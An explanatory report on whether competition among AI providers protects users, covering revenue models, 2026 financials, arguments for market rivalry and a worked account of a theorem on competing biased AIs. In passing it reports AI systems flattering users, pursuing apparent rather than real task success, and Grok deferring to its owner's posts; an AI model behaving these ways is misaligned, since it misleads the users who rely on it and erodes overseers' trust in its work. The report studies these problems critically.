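# Does competition between AI providers serve the public?

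## What competition is meant to check, and how AI providers earn money

A few companies, called *providers* in this report, develop large AI models and sell or give away access to them. These general-purpose systems underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People consult the assistants about mortgages, symptoms, contracts and code, often when they cannot check the answers themselves, and the provider may have a stake in what they are told. The traditional economic remedy for a seller who abuses that kind of position is competition from other sellers. People disagree about whether this works for AI. Some argue that competition keeps each provider honest and makes the products better and cheaper. Others argue that it rewards whatever earns the most money, including flattery and hidden advertising. Some critics doubt that the providers are numerous or independent enough to check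 each other at all.

### Capture of the assistant and capture of the rules

Competition is supposed to reduce the danger of *corporate capture*, a term that covers two rather different failures. An AI system can serve a company's interests at the expense of users or the public, or the public rules that govern the system can do so.

An assistant can favour its owner's interests over its user's. In July 2025, people using Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before replying. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and had searched for what the company or Musk might have said. The company then changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is right, nobody planned the behaviour, but a user who wanted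 an independent view could still get the owner's. Users noticed because Grok displayed its searches, and the same bias would have been much harder to spot in an assistant that hid its working.

Public rules can also come to favour a company. Time magazine reported in June 2023, using documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials over the draft AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high risk", a category that carries heavy legal duties. The text that the European Parliament approved that month no longer included earlier wording that classed such systems as inherently high risk. A company would capture the rules in this way, but these events do not prove that OpenAI did. OpenAI may have been right on the merits, and the final Act does place separate duties on the makers of general-purpose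 models.

Competition checks one of these two failures better than the other. Users who distrust one assistant can switch to another, but they can't choose a different law in place of the AI Act. Competition could limit capture of the rules only where providers want different rules, and on many questions they share an interest in lighter ones.

Law and a company's own constitution can also act as checks, alongside competition. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before first selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. This duty does not specify how much weight each gets, so it does not remove the commercial pressures described below.

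### How leaving disciplines a seller

Five terms from economics recur throughout the debate.

*Exit* means that a customer leaves one provider for another, or credibly threatens to. A diner who never returns after a bad meal has used exit, and so has a phone customer who gets a discount just by mentioning a rival's offer.

A *switching cost* is the money, effort or lost history involved in changing provider. Someone who moves a bank account may have to set up every regular payment again, which helps explain why people stay with banks they dislike.

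*Multihoming* means using several providers at the same time. A taxi driver who keeps two ride-hailing apps open and takes the better fare is multihoming. The driver can take business away from a bad app without leaving it, by accepting the next job from the other.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Noise from a late-night bar disturbs the neighbours, but that gives drinkers who like the bar no reason to go elsewhere.

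An *equilibrium* is a situation where no provider gains by changing its own strategy alone. It can be good or bad for the people it affects. Two petrol stations at the same crossroads may both keep prices low because the first to raise them would lose its customers, and drivers benefit. When the front rows at a concert stand, everyone behind them stands too. They would all be more comfortable if everyone sat, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

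The risk of losing customers gives a company a reason to fix only the problems that customers notice and care about. A restaurant's regulars, for example, can taste the food but cannot inspect the kitchen. Much of the argument about AI concerns which parts of an assistant's conduct users can judge for themselves.

### The layers of the market

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) distinguishes the developers who supply a model from the deployers who adapt it for end users. The providers in this report are the developers. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, lists the main American ones and their products: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Musk (Grok). Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a leading Chinese provider. Deployers include Cursor, a coding tool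 that combines models from several developers, and Notion, a document service that built one of its features on Claude.

Cloud firms make up a further layer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres, rent computing to developers and sell the developers' models through their own marketplaces. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three marketplaces, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The layers overlap, since Google develops Gemini but also supplies computing to Anthropic, resells Claude and owns part of Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

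Some providers release *open-weight models*, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. Alibaba does this with Qwen and still earns money by hosting the models for customers who prefer not to run them themselves. Providers also change their policies on openness. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in 2026, and that OpenAI added open-weight models while keeping its flagship models closed.

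A provider can reach its users through a consumer app or through paid programming access, usually called an API (application programming interface). In a consumer app, the provider makes most of the choices, including which model answers, what standing instructions it follows, and what it remembers about the user. With an API, the customer writes the instructions, and the customer's own software sends text to the model and receives text back. This difference affects how well customers can judge whether to switch to a rival. A software company can run the same thousand tasks through two rival models and compare the results, whereas someone chatting on a phone mostly goes by impression.

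### What each source of income rewards

AI providers earn money in four main ways, each of which creates somewhat different incentives. The discussion below is based on those incentives, and evidence is needed to establish how far providers act on them.

*Subscriptions* charge a flat monthly fee. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a guide by the investment firm inter.capital. The provider pays for the computing behind every answer but, within the plan's limits, collects the same fee from a subscriber who asks two questions a day as from one who asks fifty. It therefore gains by getting subscribers to renew while spending as little as possible on computing. Good help leads people to renew, but flattery might too, as might a long history of conversations that they would hate to lose.

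Providers usually *charge per token* for programming access. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word. Because income grows with use, providers benefit when customers trust their models with long and difficult jobs. They also benefit from padded answers and needless steps, although customers see the bill and can compare it with a rival's.

*Business contracts* cover large organisations, often with reserved capacity or negotiated discounts. They reward reliability, security and a close fit with the customer's systems, which also makes leaving expensive. The employer chooses the provider but employees use the product, so a provider can please the employer without serving the employees. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that enterprise customers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI began as more of a consumer business, but its president now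 attributes most of its revenue to enterprise sales, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

With *advertising*, advertisers pay the provider to reach its users. This rewards the provider for keeping people in the app and influencing what they buy, neither of which necessarily involves giving a good answer. OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of its total revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September. Anthropic sells no advertising, and Rijo found no sign in Anthropic's filing that it plans to.

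In a mathematical model by Xu and colleagues, a deployer learns by experience how one developer's AI model behaves and how best to adapt it, and that knowledge does not carry over to a rival's. When this learning is strong enough, the established developer does best by charging a low fee at first, because the deployer's experience will later make it harder to switch. The result is theoretical and assumes one deployer and two developers. Retention also becomes harder when the deployer can reuse its experience elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a price cut may be a response to competition, an investment in customers who will later find it hard to leave, or both.

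### The bills the providers have to meet

The strength of these incentives depends partly on how badly a provider needs the money. Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026 in an amended version of its share-sale filing, and Nolan (2026) reports them in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI has not made such a filing public, and its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, which Dina (2026) compiles in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

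| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's "adjusted" results leave out share-based pay and $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. With those costs included, it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments at a much higher price than under its multiyear deals. The two companies' revenue figures are also not fully comparable. Anthropic counts the sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the true revenue gap is probably narrower than $7 billion.

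The companies have committed to spending far more than these results bring in. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, $70 billion, is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company is in no immediate danger, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but it needs its revenue to keep growing for years.

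For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, based on the computing deals the company has disclosed. A Chinese news report, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026), gives his total as $614 billion of spending by 2030 if every contract runs to plan. The largest deals, with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), typically last five to eight years. OpenAI's own projection is higher, at about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The company expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over those years, even with revenue rising almost tenfold to $350 billion in 2030. The $856 billion is a projection rather than a debt, so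 it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $895 billion.

The mismatch in timing between Anthropic's revenue and its costs is arguably more important than the totals. Fried notes that many of its customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitments, while the company owes minimum payments for computing over multiple years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. A provider in that position has equally strong reasons to keep customers satisfied and to make leaving difficult, and we can't tell from the accounts alone which it will do.

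Rivals already appear to be holding down Anthropic's income. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Anthropic could afford some reductions because its costs have also fallen relative to revenue. Parekh calculates that it spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

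AI providers compete on speed as well as price. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*. A company with sales like that loses a lot of revenue when a release is late, whether the delay comes from a technical fault or an extra round of safety tests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work on its own, only as part of an industry-wide slowdown. If the other providers reason the same way, they are like the standing concertgoers: each may prefer that everyone slow down, but none gains by doing so alone.

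## The case that rivalry keeps providers honest and improves their products

Defenders of competition expect commercial pressure to benefit users. A provider that depends on new sales every few months has to find out what customers want and supply it before its rivals do. If it biases its assistant towards its own interests or lets quality slip, customers have a reason to switch.

### Who makes the case

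*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026), an essay for the Civitas Institute, makes the broadest version of this case. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that companies in a concentrated market have too little reason to give consumers what they want and can charge more for inferior products. His main historical example is Western Union, which absorbed its competitors and dominated the American telegraph for decades. Around 1883 Americans paid 38 cents to send ten words, while people in England paid 25 cents to send twenty, about a third as much per word.

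Frazier credits the cheaper telegrams to a more competitive European market, but that can't be right for England. The British government had nationalised the inland telegraph companies in 1870, so the cheaper service there came from a state monopoly run by the Post Office. The comparison still shows how much an unchecked private monopoly can cost its customers.

In *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that consumer preferences and regulation will shape what AI systems favour and refuse more than the developers' own values will. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worried about which team would first build an AI with general abilities, and what values that team would give it. Barnett expects gradual improvement across many systems, with no clear "first". He argues that companies that ignore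 their customers usually lose out to companies that don't, and that the law constrains all of them. He offers this as a first approximation and names some things that could weaken it, including economies of scale that leave only a few developers, a government takeover of the industry, and the political power that developers might gain from their new wealth.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that the rush to release new models has also pushed companies to build better tools for *alignment*, the work of getting a model to do what people intend without deceiving or sabotaging them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a mathematical version of the general idea, setting out conditions under which several differently biased AIs can together serve a user almost as well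 as an unbiased one.

### Leaving, copying and selling trust

Much of the case depends on customers taking their business to providers with better products, and large companies have done so without breaking completely with their other providers. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, once used only OpenAI's models for the Copilot assistant in its office software. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Microsoft switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations after finding it better at them. The design company Figma chose Claude for a tool that builds working apps from typed instructions, but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features.

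The technology writer Anil Dash wants to make this kind of substitution routine. Dash (2026) describes software that sits between users and providers and picks the best model for each job. Every provider would have to stay compatible with its competitors, and Dash writes that "they should know that they could go away at any time." If the threat of replacement is credible, most customers never need to switch.

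Customers who don't switch providers can also benefit, because rivals copy improvements. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Anthropic's chief executive gave an example. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter safeguards as its models become capable of greater harm. Amodei said the other companies followed within a few months. He was describing his own company's influence, and publishing a policy does not show how strict it is.

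Copying is easier to demonstrate for capability and price. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes "fast followers", mostly makers of open-weight models, who regularly release something that would have led the field six months earlier. The paper gives two reasons why following is cheap. The computing needed for each further gain in performance rises steeply, so a company that stops slightly short of the best can save most of the cost. By one estimate the paper cites, better training methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years.

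Leading companies can therefore charge a high price for an advantage only for a short time. OpenAI initially charged $10 for every million tokens that customers sent to its o3 model, and in August 2025 it launched the more capable GPT-5 at $1.25. But Goldstein and Salib suggest that a little temporary market power may be good for innovation, because nobody earns much from inventing if rivals can copy an invention at once.

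Providers can also compete on trustworthiness. Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". A Salesforce manager said that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Frazier argues that corporate customers will prefer the safer model when two developers offer similar capabilities, and he suggests that companies may be slower to adopt Grok than ChatGPT for this reason.

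Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks such as coding, which suggests that safety helps most when products are otherwise similar. Businesses also worry about specific dangers, such as a model revealing company secrets or producing hate speech under their name, and have less reason to pay for research that benefits everyone. Amodei said that Anthropic's research into the inner workings of models had no commercial value for its first four years. The company funded that research despite competition, and its founders had left OpenAI partly out of concern about commercial priorities. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes Amodei's fear that market incentives could undermine safety.

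### The evidence that models became safer

Rinehart relies on automated audits, in which one AI system holds realistic conversations with the model being tested to draw out deception, sabotage, *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts support) and other misconduct. A second AI system scores the conversations. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, behaved much better than the Claude models released that May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Rinehart notes that xAI was an exception.

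These results show that models improved while companies were competing, but not that competition caused the improvement. Leike gives a technical explanation, that fairly simple additions to the training had large effects. Competition may well have given companies a reason to pay for that work, but xAI faced the same rivals and its models did not follow the trend.

Leike also says it would be easy to make an "evil version" of Claude that was just as capable. This matters for corporate capture because better methods for controlling a model help its developer pursue any aim, including making an assistant that quietly favours the developer.

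Other researchers are less impressed by the models themselves. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current systems tend to pursue "apparent task success", which can differ from doing the task well. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that models have become more aligned on several measures but argues that the gains are too small given the higher stakes of greater capability. Rinehart sees no guarantee that the trend will continue.

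### Rivals as inspectors, newcomers and lobbyists

A company can win customers by pointing out what is wrong with a competitor's product. Amodei told Kahn that consumer businesses tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He did not name OpenAI, but Kahn thought the description fitted some of its recent moves. The warning was useful to the public and was also a sales pitch. Leike's audit comparison is easier to trust, because it rated a competitor's model level with his own company's best. Companies have much less reason to publicise a competitor's fault when their own products share it.

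Established companies also face pressure from newcomers, since even a firm that has beaten every current rival can be challenged by a new one. Goldstein and Salib recall that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had money and vast computing resources, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Then in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that far outperformed GPT-4, and reported a training cost of just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. Critics objected that the lower figure omits the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that others can now build on DeepSeek's published work.

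Frazier is less confident about new companies entering the market. In January 2026 he put OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60% and called the signs of new competition "faint and flickering". Five months later ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). But consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, so the main challenger was Google, an established company. Frazier wants governments to help smaller entrants by opening up public datasets, funding shared research and building computing centres that researchers and start-ups can afford to use.

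Finally, Frazier argues that regulators in a smaller market are more vulnerable to capture. This is plausible because a single dominant company keeps all the gains from successful lobbying and may supply much of the expertise officials rely on. When there are many companies, each gets only part of the gain, and some will argue for the opposite policy. For example, Anthropic supports limits on exports of AI chips to China, and Kahn reports that this has brought it into conflict with Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. Officials who hear from both companies learn more than they would from either alone.

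A company can also seek rules that hurt its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win support for regulations that it was best placed to meet. Even when an industry has many large firms, they may not oppose such rules. Frazier's other historical example is the drug industry, where he thinks the many large firms are content with heavy regulation because it protects them from start-ups.

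### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called it *exit* when dissatisfied customers leave, and *voice* when they stay and try to change things through complaints, petitions or bad publicity. Exit usually takes less effort, at least where a good alternative exists, but managers who see sales falling may not know what went wrong. They can learn this from complaints, which are easier to ignore when nobody is likely to leave. Voice seems to have worked on xAI, which changed Grok's instructions after users publicised its searches for Musk's posts.

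Hirschman did not think easier exit always helped. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. He also described a market in which all the competing products share a fault that customers discover only through use. Each company loses dissatisfied customers to the others and gains theirs. Sales hold steady, so no company has much reason to fix the fault, and customers keep trying new brands when they might have demanded a better product. If every assistant flattered its users, people could switch constantly and still not find an honest one.

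### Four premises

The case for competition rests on four premises: customers can leave, they want what is good for them, they can tell when they are not getting it, and they are the ones harmed by bad conduct. Frazier's two conditions, informed consumers and a diverse range of models, cover the third premise and part of the first. The evidence on all four comes later, after a look at what would go wrong if each were false.

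If customers cannot leave, a provider can raise prices or cut quality, and complaints lose most of their force. Providers may still compete, but mainly for people who have not yet committed to one, as with the low introductory fees in Xu and colleagues' model. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a similar pattern among internet platforms. The platforms championed openness while growing, then closed their systems once dominant, and switching costs rose.

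When customers want something that is bad for them, competition pushes providers to supply it. If users prefer flattery, rivals copy the most flattering assistant and newcomers try to outdo it. Stronger competition makes this worse, since a complacent monopolist might not have bothered. Barnett's prediction could still come true, because it concerns whose preferences shape AI, not whether they are wise. Defenders of markets are often reluctant, with some reason, to judge what is good for other people, but a modest standard is enough here, such as what users would endorse once they knew the consequences. For example, someone who enjoyed hearing that their business plan was brilliant may feel differently after losing their savings on it.

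The third premise fails when customers can't judge what they receive. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars withdraw from the market and average quality falls. Similarly, a provider that spends money on making its answers more honest gains little if users can't see the difference, while a rival can skip the expense and charge less. Even if customers could leave easily, they would not know when to leave or where to go. Exposure by rivals and outside testing matter most here, because either can reveal what ordinary use does not.

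Finally, customers may not be the people harmed by bad conduct. A fraudster wants a model that writes convincing scam messages, and a provider that refuses may lose the sale to one that doesn't. The victims aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Legal liability can make customers pay for some of the harm, and Frazier expects insurers and company boards to examine a model's risks because AI incidents are expensive. But liability works only when someone can trace the harm to the customer and the customer can afford to pay for it.

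Frazier accepts that more developers at the frontier could make the worst outcomes more likely, including the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of human control over AI. He still prefers competition, because he regards these harms as possible and the stagnation caused by concentration as certain. Goldstein and Salib's argument about innovation gives some reason to doubt that stagnation is certain. Even if it is, a small chance of catastrophe could outweigh years of slower progress and higher prices.

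## A mathematical argument that competing biased AIs can serve the user

So far the case for competition has relied mostly on examples, which cannot show when competition would fail. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, the computer scientist Natalie Collina and four colleagues prove one part of the case as a theorem about a market in which every AI is biased. The theorem's main condition helps distinguish biases that competition removes from those it may leave in place.

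### The doctor, the providers and the order of play

The motivating example is a doctor who asks several AI models which drug to prescribe, each built or sponsored by a different drug company. Every company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug, so no model is neutral. Still, a patient who gets one company's drug does not get another's, which suggests that the companies' biases might cancel out.

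The general model has one user, such as a doctor, and several AI providers. The user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on something she cannot observe, such as which drug suits her patient. She has some information that the AIs lack, perhaps from examining the patient, and the AIs all have the same information, some of which she lacks. The user's and providers' payoffs depend only on her action and the facts. A drug company therefore gains when the doctor prescribes its drug, whichever AI she consulted.

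Each provider first commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how its model will respond at every point in any conversation. Releasing a trained model with fixed parameters is roughly this kind of commitment. The user then sees all the rules and responds in whatever way serves her best. The set-up extends Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics that studies how far an informed party can steer someone else by deciding in advance what to reveal.

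Of the several versions analysed, the *best-AI selection game* needs the fewest extra assumptions. The user evaluates every model, then consults only the one that would give her the highest average payoff. A hospital does roughly this when it tries out several products and then signs a contract with one provider.

### The market alignment condition

The result depends on the *market alignment condition*: a weighted combination of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's interests. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none below zero and together adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y

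−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

Here u is the user's payoff, U₁ is the first provider's payoff, and ε is the combination's largest possible error. The constant does not affect a provider's choices, because the provider gets it whatever happens. When ε is zero, the combination matches the user's interests exactly, even if each provider is badly biased.

Nobody has to know the weights, and they are unrelated to market share. A provider with entirely hostile aims can have a weight of zero, so its arrival doesn't break the condition. Allowing negative weights would defeat the condition's purpose, because a provider that always wanted the user to fail could then satisfy it. Its payoff multiplied by −1 would match her interests perfectly, but the provider would never want to help her.

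In any equilibrium of the selection game, the user's average payoff is provably at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one whose provider wants exactly what she wants. If the aligned AI would give her 0.9 on average and the error ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.8 on average.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the user gets less than the theorem promises. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule that the aligned AI would use. The user would then choose that provider, because its model would be better for her than any other. The outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.

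In an equilibrium, no provider can gain from such a switch, so each does at least as well under the existing outcome as under the aligned one. The same is therefore true of any weighted average of their payoffs with nonnegative weights. But the weighted average matches the user's payoff to within ε. If the aligned outcome would raise her payoff by more than 2ε, it would also raise the average, even if the average overstates her current payoff by ε and understates her new one by ε. At least one provider would then gain by offering the aligned rule, so the existing outcome could not be an equilibrium.

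### Two drugs and two biased providers

Suppose that drug 1 is right for 60% of patients and drug 2 for the other 40%. Both providers' models can tell which drug a patient needs, but the doctor can't. Her payoff is 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Provider 1 gets the doctor's payoff, plus 0.6 if she uses drug 1 and minus 0.6 if she uses drug 2. Provider 2 has the opposite bias. The average of the two providers' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff, so the condition holds with weights of one half and no error.

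If provider 1 has no rival, its model doesn't tell the doctor which drug is right for each patient. The doctor then prescribes drug 1 to everyone and is right 60% of the time, which gives provider 1 a payoff of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the model disclosed everything, the doctor would always be right, but she would prescribe drug 2 to 40% of her patients, and provider 1's payoff would be 1 + 0.36 − 0.24 = 1.12.

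The table shows what happens when both providers are present.

| | Doctor | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model discloses | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| At least one model discloses | 1 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Provider 2 gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 if it stays silent and 0.88 if it discloses. It therefore discloses, the doctor chooses its model, and she gets 1. Provider 1 loses 0.08 but cannot prevent this, because the doctor will ignore a silent model. In both rows the providers' payoffs add up to twice the doctor's, so whenever the doctor gets less than 1, at least one provider can gain by disclosing.

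Provider 2 would do slightly better with a slanted model than with an honest one if provider 1 did not respond. Its model could recommend drug 2 to every patient who needs it and to two-thirds of those who need drug 1. Half of the patients with that recommendation would need drug 2, so the doctor would have no reason to overrule it. Provider 2 would get 0.96, while the doctor would still be right only 60% of the time. But provider 1 would get only 0.24, and it could win the doctor over with a more honest model. Neither provider can keep a slanted model, because the other would gain by offering the doctor a better one.

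This works only if the providers respond to each other, as a courtroom example in the same paper shows. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. Suppose each lawyer behaves as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor then reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to win some acquittals. Even after combining both accounts, the judge averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, while full information would give her 2. So a user can consult several biased AIs and still learn nothing useful if their providers ignore one another.

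### Biases that the providers share

Now suppose that both providers favour drug 1. Each gets 1.2 when the doctor knows nothing and 1.12 when she knows everything, so neither discloses and she stays at 0.6. Adding more providers with the same bias would change nothing. Non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that every provider shares. The error in the market alignment condition is now 0.6, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is less than the 0.6 she gets by guessing.

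Competition can therefore cancel opposed biases, but the theorem doesn't show that it cancels shared ones. AI providers have many opposed interests, such as whose cloud service or office software a customer should buy, and they also have some in common. Many of them earn more when people use AI more, even when a shorter answer or a conversation with a friend would have been better. Flattery may be another shared bias if it brings users back, and so may advertising if most providers come to depend on it. In the paper's example, all the drug companies would rather the doctor prescribed a drug than advised rest, although this shared interest is weaker because a company gains nothing from a rival's sale.

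In the drug example, a shared bias does harm only if it exceeds 0.5. Below that level, the provider's own stake in a correct prescription outweighs the bias, and even a monopolist would disclose. A single unbiased provider can also be enough to protect the doctor. It would get 1 from disclosing and 0.6 from silence, so it would disclose, and the doctor would choose it over any number of biased rivals.

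The model also leaves out the money a provider earns when a customer chooses it. Suppose the chosen provider collects a fee. When both providers favour drug 1 and both are silent, the one without the contract could win it by disclosing, but would lose 0.08 by doing so. Any fee above 0.08 would make disclosure worthwhile, and the shared silence would break down. This suggests that a shared bias survives when it is worth more to the providers than the customers they could win by dropping it, or when customers cannot recognise the better product.

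### Tests on moral judgements, films and opinion polls

The paper tests whether combinations of imperfect AIs come closer to a person's preferences than single AIs do. For moral judgements, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated 1,000 scenarios from a dataset called ETHICS after being told to act as an everyday person with common sense. Those ratings stood in for the user's interests. Another model reworded the instructions in 100 ways, producing 100 slightly different "AIs". The best weighted combination of these had about 52% less squared error than the best single one.

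On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the average ratings of real people represented the user. The best combination reduced the error by about 75%, or 71% when the weights had to add up to one. A simple average did worse than the best single AI, so the choice of weights mattered. The best combinations gave weight to only about 18 of the 100 AIs on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Starting from six distinct characters gave similar results. These included a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, and fans of different genres for the films.

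The third test used OpinionQA, which pairs Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with the answers of nine language models. It covered a sample of 50 respondents from each of several survey panels. The best combination of the models' answers with non-negative weights was consistently closer to a respondent's answers than the best single model, and the error generally fell with more models.

These results support the idea that a mixture of models can match someone's preferences when no single model does, but they are much weaker evidence about companies. In the ETHICS test, the "user" and all the "AIs" were the same underlying model, so they shared any bias built into it, and that bias could not count as an error. None of the tests measured commercial interests, and a model's opinion of a film is little evidence of what its provider would gain by recommending it. The theorem also requires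 a limit on the largest error, whereas the tests measured average error.

The 2026 conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* also reports separate simulations of the competition itself, which computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user usually did better than the theorem guarantees, occasionally did exactly as well, and never did worse. In most cases, moving from one provider to two helped her significantly. That is encouraging for a market with only a few large companies, provided that they have suitably different interests. When this condition failed, competition did not always help her.

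### Many users with different interests

The original model has a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things, and finds that the result depends on whether providers can offer each user a different AI model.

They begin with a version of the condition for many users, which they call weak market alignment. Each provider's payoff must split into parts, one for each user's actions. For each user, some non-negative combination of the providers' parts that concern her must come close to her interests. Under this condition, if the providers can personalise their models, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an AI aligned to her. A provider that sees one user getting bad advice can offer her better advice without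 changing what other users receive.

The guarantee can fail when each provider gives all users the same model, as with open-weight models and anonymous API access. In the paper's example, two users need to know the same fact, and each can either act on it or give up and accept a small, certain payoff. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 2 gives up. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If both providers reveal nothing, both users give up and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that released a helpful model would inform both users and get only 1/3, so neither provider releases one.

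With personalised models, provider 1 informs user 1, provider 2 informs user 2, and both users do well. Each provider gets 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent. The paper compares this to a known result about personalised prices, in which firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete away their profits.

Anonymous models can still serve everyone under a stricter condition, strong market alignment. Each provider in some group must have a payoff that is a non-negative combination of the users' payoffs, so that no provider in the group gains from a user's loss. Every user must also matter to at least one of these providers. If the providers can also disclose all they know, each user is assured of a good outcome. But a new user can break this guarantee. In one example, a provider serves its only user perfectly until a second user arrives, whom it would rather keep uninformed.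 It then stops disclosing to both, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, a newcomer does not affect existing users' guarantees.

Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. Combinations of more models fitted the groups' opinions better, although some groups were consistently harder to match. The very conservative group was the hardest to match among political groups.

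The strict condition was harder to satisfy. Its error was 30 to 40% larger, and the theorem multiplies that error by a factor that grows as the providers' payoffs depend less on a given user. For the worst-served political group, the factor was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two more models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude. Even with a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 would weaken the guarantee by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

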